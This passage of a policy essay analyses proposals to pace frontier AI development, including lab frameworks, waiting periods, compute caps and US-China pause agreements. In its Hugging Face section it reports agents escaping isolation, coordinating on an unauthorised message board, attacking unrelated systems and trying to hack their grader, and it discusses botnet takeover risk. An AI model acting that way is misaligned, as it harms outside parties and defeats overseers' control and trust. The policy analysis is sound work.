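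The argument is weaker when applied to loss of control. Suppose each of five models has an independent 5% chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe. The total risk is 22.6%, and withdrawing one model lowers it to 18.5%. The fifth model therefore adds about 4 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as the 5 points it would add if it were the only model.

Anthropic has placed some limits on its use of this argument. If it relies on such a comparison, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, explain the benefits of going ahead and report what it has done to encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must both approve. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, so this check may be weaker than it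 appears.

OpenAI had added its own clause about rivals to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has reduced the risk enough. At the "Critical" level, it also needs safeguards during development. But OpenAI may adjust these requirements if another frontier lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

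Fortune (2025) cited critics including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The clause could let the least careful lab lower every lab's standards, if each of the others moves to a level only slightly better. OpenAI's conditions, especially the public announcement, make that less likely. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them, and a company can nearly always argue that one more risky model adds little risk. OpenAI has since written its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act, and it still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own rules.

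Google DeepMind's 2025 framework contains a similar reservation. The company recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do much less good if only one lab adopts them, and says its own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. Protecting one model from theft, for example, doesn't help much if thieves can take an equally dangerous one from another lab.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded in February 2026 that Anthropic had broken its word, and some decided that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything. GovAI was more sympathetic. It thought a company should be honest about its constraints instead of maintaining a commitment it wouldn't follow in practice, and it valued the new reports, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic must assess its models' risks.

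GovAI is probably right that a promise nobody intends to keep is worse than none. But a promise to pause is mainly meant to bind a company when it would rather continue, and Anthropic changed its promise before reaching that point. A government that delays legislation because of such commitments is relying on documents that labs can rewrite within months.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI was worried that the last stages of development would become a race without enough time for safety.

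OpenAI's Charter made a careful rival's success a reason for the company to stop, whereas under its 2025 framework it can relax its own requirements in response to a careless rival's release. A company could in principle follow both rules, because they cover different rivals. Neither rule requires OpenAI to slow down when a careless rival is ahead, and Anthropic doesn't address that case either.

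By 2026 someone could have argued from Amodei's forecast that the trigger was close, since Anthropic was one of the labs most likely to build a "country of geniuses". OpenAI kept competing, and could reasonably reply that it didn't share the forecast or that it was just as likely to succeed first. It could also deny that Anthropic was careful enough. The Charter left these judgements to OpenAI, and a company that believes in its own approach to safety will rarely make them in a competitor's favour.

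OpenAI would also have given up much less by keeping the promise in 2018, when it was a non-profit research laboratory with few customers. A lab of Anthropic's present size that kept such a promise would have to explain to its shareholders why it was helping a competitor, and it would still owe its suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars.

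## The same forecast as a reason to slow down

A lab that fears its rivals can't easily slow down alone, even if many of its staff think the industry is going too fast. In July 2026, more than a thousand such employees asked the US government for help.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) starts from the forecast that the leading companies could be close to automating AI research, which people also use to justify racing. The signatories feared that AI capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they wanted the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, though they didn't ask for one immediately.

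Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported on 28 July that the letter's signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The number of signatories later reached 1,171, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan. The letter is harder to dismiss as a sales pitch than most company forecasts because the signatories are asking for a way to limit what their employers do.

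### The attack on Hugging Face

That same summer, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by writing and running programs. OpenAI had meant to keep about 700 of them isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how they coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board.

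The attack helped change Dario Amodei's mind about the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) notes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system that graded their work. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. They did little damage, but he worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

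His other reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The incident showed that agents could misbehave together in a way their developer hadn't intended, but not how soon such a group would be catastrophic, so the "six to 12 months" still came from a forecast.

Amodei proposed three steps:

- Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices.
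- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei wanted labs to take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He stressed that this pacing doesn't mean halting training.

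### Why not in 2023?

People called for a pause as early as 2023, but Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, cheating or hacking. Studying them to learn how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models do misbehave in ways worth studying, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

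Gan's work on the timing of pauses helps show what this argument requires. In the scenario described earlier, 18 months of full-speed development carry a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause for safety research at the start lowers that chance to 15%. Pausing at the start is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting is clearly better only if half of what researchers learn early also stops being useful for later models. The best time to pause is then about nine months in, but this lowers the risk only slightly more than pausing at the start, to 27% instead of 30%.

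The scenario begins with AI far more capable than any model of 2023, so it doesn't show whether a pause that year would have helped. But it suggests that better research opportunities later are not enough to justify waiting. Amodei's argument also depends on his claim that research on the old models would have taught people almost nothing about the new ones. That is plausible for swarms of agents, but less plausible for secure data centres, trained inspectors and legal powers, which take years to put in place whatever the current models can do.

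### From a slogan to a number of days

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which he describes as an early outline of possible legislation. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But the legislation he outlines would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and would limit the speed of recursive self-improvement.

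Under the speed limit, a lab that trained a significantly better model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic will try a 14-day version by itself. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had also delayed training. It delayed one large training run by six weeks while other research continued.

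OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of limit on the same day, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Labs would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested gauging ability by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

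Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss in a scaling law, so labs can measure it precisely and predict it before training. But, as described earlier, loss is a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, made this objection on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and can become more capable without getting better at predicting text.

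### How much delay the proposals would buy

The AI Futures Project has used its model of AI progress to estimate the effect of several measures. The estimates appear in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one large training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
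| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks for AI as good as the best human AI researchers, 4 weeks for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same two levels |
| 15% cap on compute for capability research, from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion |

Amodei hoped to gain a year or two, so his waiting period falls well short of his aim. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, reached a similar figure for superintelligence. They explain that the delay is short because a lab can keep working during the wait with its best older AI model, which is only slightly worse. But they used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

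A waiting period has more effect when AI is improving faster. If the help that researchers get from AI doubles every four months, a two-month-old model gives about 71% as much help as the newest one. If the help doubles every month, the older model gives only 25% as much. This gives some support to Amodei's description of the wait as "a control rod", the part that slows a nuclear reactor, because the wait has the most effect when progress is closest to getting out of control.

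Larsen and Dean's cap would work sooner. A lab would log every job on its chips, sort them by whether they make AI more capable, have an outside auditor check the totals, and publish them. It would then move compute from capability research to serving customers and safety research. In their example disclosure, capability research takes 64% of a lab's compute. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, cutting that share to 15% would roughly halve research speed.

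The effect would wear off unless regulators kept lowering the cap. If a lab's total compute doubled every six months, 15% of the new total would equal 64% of the original total after about 13 months. This fits Larsen and Dean's rough estimate of a year's delay. They call that delay "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

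The cap also depends on separating capabilities research from safety research, which is hard. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable toward the cap, even if it also makes them safer, but they admit that many cases are borderline. A lab would have an incentive to call its experiments safety research. An earlier proposal from the group, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), would address this by making labs publish nearly all the code and results of their required safety work. A company is less likely to pass off valuable capabilities research as safety work if its competitors can read the results.

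A waiting period is easier to define, though someone still has to decide which models are new enough to count. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) suggests that a lab start the waiting period by sending an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each model version. Until the period ended, the lab could use that version only for safety tests. An auditor can check this without judging the purpose of thousands of experiments.

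In the forum post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods before deployment, or slightly better, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later.

Gan finds a larger difference when a foreign rival ignores the rules. The chance of catastrophe is then 80% without pacing. It falls to 41% if the leading country limits capability research to 5% of compute and gives 25% to safety, but rises to 87% if researchers have to use old models, because most of the slowdown then comes late, when AI is already dangerous and the rival can draw level. The last result is a weaker objection to Amodei's plan than it looks, since the lag in Gan's related paper is 21 months rather than two or three.

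### How much delay a lead allows

All these plans assume that the leading country can afford to lose some time. Gan works out how much with a fuller version of the earlier catch-up calculation. If *F* is the leader's capability and *F*ᵦ the follower's, the follower advances each month by

own research + *δ*(*F* − *F*ᵦ)

The second part is spillover, which closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month, about 10.6% in the main scenario. The follower's own research speeds up as it gets more compute and better models, but spillover shrinks as the gap closes, so a follower six months behind catches up more slowly the more it relies on spillover.

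| Follower's own research speed, compared with the leader's | Share of its progress from spillover | Time to catch a halted leader |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | None | 6 months |
| 100% (equal compute) | None | 4.4 months |

Gan's main scenario is the top row, in which the follower's own research is equivalent to 1.7% of the leader's compute. The length of a safe pause depends on how much of China's progress comes from spillover, which nobody has measured.

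*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, argues that the US lead over China in AI compute deserves more attention than its lead in research. The United States is only a few months ahead in research but has about nine times as much AI compute. A leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which may let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese lab's speed with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

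Having more compute would also let the United States run more AI workers than China. If China used half its compute for research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else. Parrack thinks that would be enough to run several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker.

The argument is persuasive about how much spare capacity the United States has, but matching China's research speed would not preserve the American lead, because China would also benefit from spillover from American research. At Gan's rate, if both countries' own research moved equally fast, the gap would halve about every six and a half months. To keep its lead, a country that paces itself has to do more research than its rival or stop its own discoveries from leaking. Parrack accepts that the lead is unreliable while China can steal or distil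 American models, and counts time to improve security among the benefits of pacing.

Parrack's own figures also suggest that the United States could not stop for a full year. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a lab with 3.5 times less compute works at about 53% of the leader's speed. That speed falls between the third and fourth rows of Gan's table, so a Chinese lab six months behind would catch a halted American one in about seven months. Pacing leaves more time than a halt because the leader keeps making progress.

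Parrack considers three ways in which the compute advantage could fail to protect the United States:

- **China pools its compute and the United States can't.** If the leading Chinese lab has a third of China's AI compute, pooling all of it would cut the American lab's advantage from 3.5 times to about 1.2 times. This is a serious problem, because American labs compete with one another and might not be able to combine their chips quickly.
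- **Export controls fail.** Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* cites a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without smuggling, 10 times as much with it, and only about twice as much if it freely sold China advanced chips. Controls on chips therefore affect how long the country could afford to go slowly.
- **The United States loses its lead by accident.** Outsiders can test only the models that Chinese labs release, so American officials might discover too late that a rival had passed them. A paced lab could react fairly quickly by moving chips from customers back to research, but only after somebody noticed.

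Astral Codex Ten's compute argument is sometimes useful to supporters of pacing, but it concerns much lighter rules. If safety laws add 2% to the cost of training, a tenfold advantage becomes 9.8-fold. Cutting research compute from 64% to 15% would reduce the same advantage to about 2.3-fold. The United States can easily absorb disclosure rules and safety tests, but this is weak evidence about whether it can absorb a year's delay.

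Parrack also suggests that labs might lose no time by going slower. OpenAI lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and it has told more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. Some of these setbacks might not have happened at a steadier pace. This gives a careless lab a self-interested reason to slow down, but the reason is weaker for a lab that has had fewer accidents.

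Slowing AI development in the United States would also slow China somewhat. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out that Chinese labs would have weaker American models to distil and less advanced algorithms to steal.

### Chips that accumulate during a delay

A delay to research doesn't normally stop companies from building data centres, so they have more chips when the delay ends. This spare capacity, called a compute overhang, can undo much of the delay.

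In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months and research speed grows with the square root of compute. A lab that paused for a year and then returned to full speed would have four times as much compute and do research twice as fast. Gan's equations imply that it would get from automated software engineering to the final level in about 11 months instead of 18. The one-year pause would delay the final level by only about five months, and the most dangerous part would go by faster.

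Regulators can avoid this by also limiting research after the pause. Gan shows that a lab starting a year late can repeat its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research or customers. Overhang is therefore dangerous if labs can use the extra chips as they like, but helpful if a rule keeps research at its old pace.

Gan uses this to ask whether a government could promise both to keep the chance of catastrophe below about 5% a month and to delay each level of AI capability by no more than a year, so that a rival couldn't overtake. Without any safety research, the final model in the scenario would be 57 times as dangerous as the first promise allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times to meet that limit. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a lab's compute, so the work would take about 17 months, and researchers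 would have 30 months before the deadline.

Some of those 30 months also have to go to building the AI, and safety research may be less productive than Gan assumes. If it is less than 57% as productive, no plan can keep both promises. Gan's own plan works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. Under this plan, the lab spends a year only on safety research, then follows its original path with an eighth of its compute and gives the rest to safety. At 69% productivity, this lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% in the main full-speed scenario.

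Customers would lose 13% of the value they would otherwise get from AI over five years, and they would get nothing for the first 30 months. A lab with Anthropic's commitments to its suppliers would run out of money long before then unless a government paid its bills. If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes in the main scenario, a milder plan with seven and a half months of safety research at the start would reduce the five-year value by 4.1%.

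These numbers are scenario inputs and their consequences, not estimates of the real risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the year's deadline come from an example by the AI Futures Project. The productivity of safety research comes from the same group's judgement that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan built that judgement into the model, so its results aren't independent evidence that extra time makes AI safer. Other forecasts of the danger are much lower. Gan cites one group's estimate of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%.

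### A pause agreement with a time limit

Overhang is a bigger problem when two countries agree to pause. Their visible capabilities stay the same, but each month both have more chips they could use to cheat. In Gan's scenario, a follower that secretly restarts its research at the start of the pause needs 12 months to reach the leader's level. If it restarts after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The longer the pause lasts, the less time the other country has to find out and respond.

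Gan gives each outcome a value. A country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 3.2 if it gets ahead in secret. If the other country catches it in time, both go back to racing and it gets 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance *q* of being caught in time satisfies

*q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

This requires *q* to be at least 32%. As the time available shrinks, inspectors have to look harder to keep *q* that high, which makes monitoring more expensive. Neither country will accept a monitoring cost above 1.5, the difference in payoff between pausing together and racing together. In the main example, the cost reaches that limit after 18.9 months, and the agreement is no longer worth keeping.

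The date moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| Each country matches the other's safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Restarting research takes a month | Month 14.8 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
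| Follower gets 41% of its progress from spillover, not 81% | Month 2.5 |

The last row is discouraging if Parrack's figures are right, since they imply an even more self-reliant rival. An agreement between near equals would need cheap monitoring from the first day. Gan also runs the example with the full scenario's much higher risks. Racing is then so dangerous that the leader would at first rather let cheating go unanswered than resume the race. The leader's threat to resume it becomes believable only after six months of safety research, so the agreement can hold from about month six to month ten.

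Gan assumes that chips keep accumulating, so an agreement that also limited chip production or kept new chips in monitored data centres could last longer. Gan also assumes that a country loses as soon as its rival overtakes it. But in the main example, a leader that ignored its rival's cheating until its planned restart would still reach the final level first. How long an agreement can last therefore depends partly on what a country can do with a temporary lead.

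The AI Futures Project's own plan for an international agreement includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. That is more than three times as long as the agreement holds in Gan's main example, so the pause would need much cheaper monitoring or limits on the chips themselves.

The gain from a pause also depends on what happens to the follower's AI after the leader finishes. If the leader can somehow end the danger for everyone, a two-year pause by both countries lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%. If the follower goes on to finish its own dangerous AI, the chance falls only from 99% to 79%. Halting first and hoping to contain the rival later works only under the more optimistic assumption.

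### Objections to pacing

Some critics doubt the labs' motives. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to control (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, 2026). The worry is reasonable because large labs can afford evaluators and auditors more easily than small ones, and a waiting period for everyone keeps the leading lab ahead.

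But parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company seeking protection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying the law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes. Labs usually prefer a single weak federal law. The plan's details are a better test of whether it serves the public than Anthropic's undisputed stake in it.

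The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had similar doubts when Anthropic suggested a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he told Scientific American, adding that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Anthropic has since let in outside evaluators and accepted a wait that its rivals don't have, but this only partly eases these doubts because the wait is too short to set it back much.

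In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days almost too short to discuss. He had earlier compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 50. After the November essay, he changed the offer to 85 km/h. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would lead to dangerously capable AI, in which case six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks.

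The case for a longer wait depends on how much time safety research needs, and Amodei disagrees with many of his critics about that. He thinks a year or two would help greatly and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown. Without a measurement of how well safety research works, neither can show that the other is wrong. But if Lifland is right, no American lead is long enough for that slowdown, so the United States needs an agreement with China.

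Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. This plan is riskier than Amodei's if talks fail, since the United States would have used up some of its lead. But it would also test whether China is willing to stop, which people can otherwise only guess.

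An early date also changes whom supporters of a slowdown try to persuade. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 without a slowdown, and concludes that the world may need aggressive pacing or a pause within six to twelve months. Congress rarely acts that fast. Jurkovic recommends persuading the labs directly or lobbying California, and turning to the federal government only after an incident about ten times as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

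Amodei's answer on China is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and can tighten chip controls at the same time. Mowshowitz agrees. But tighter controls could make Beijing less willing to accept the inspections that a long pause would require. So far the two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. A hotline could help them manage an accident that both want to stop, but it would not reveal a secret training run.
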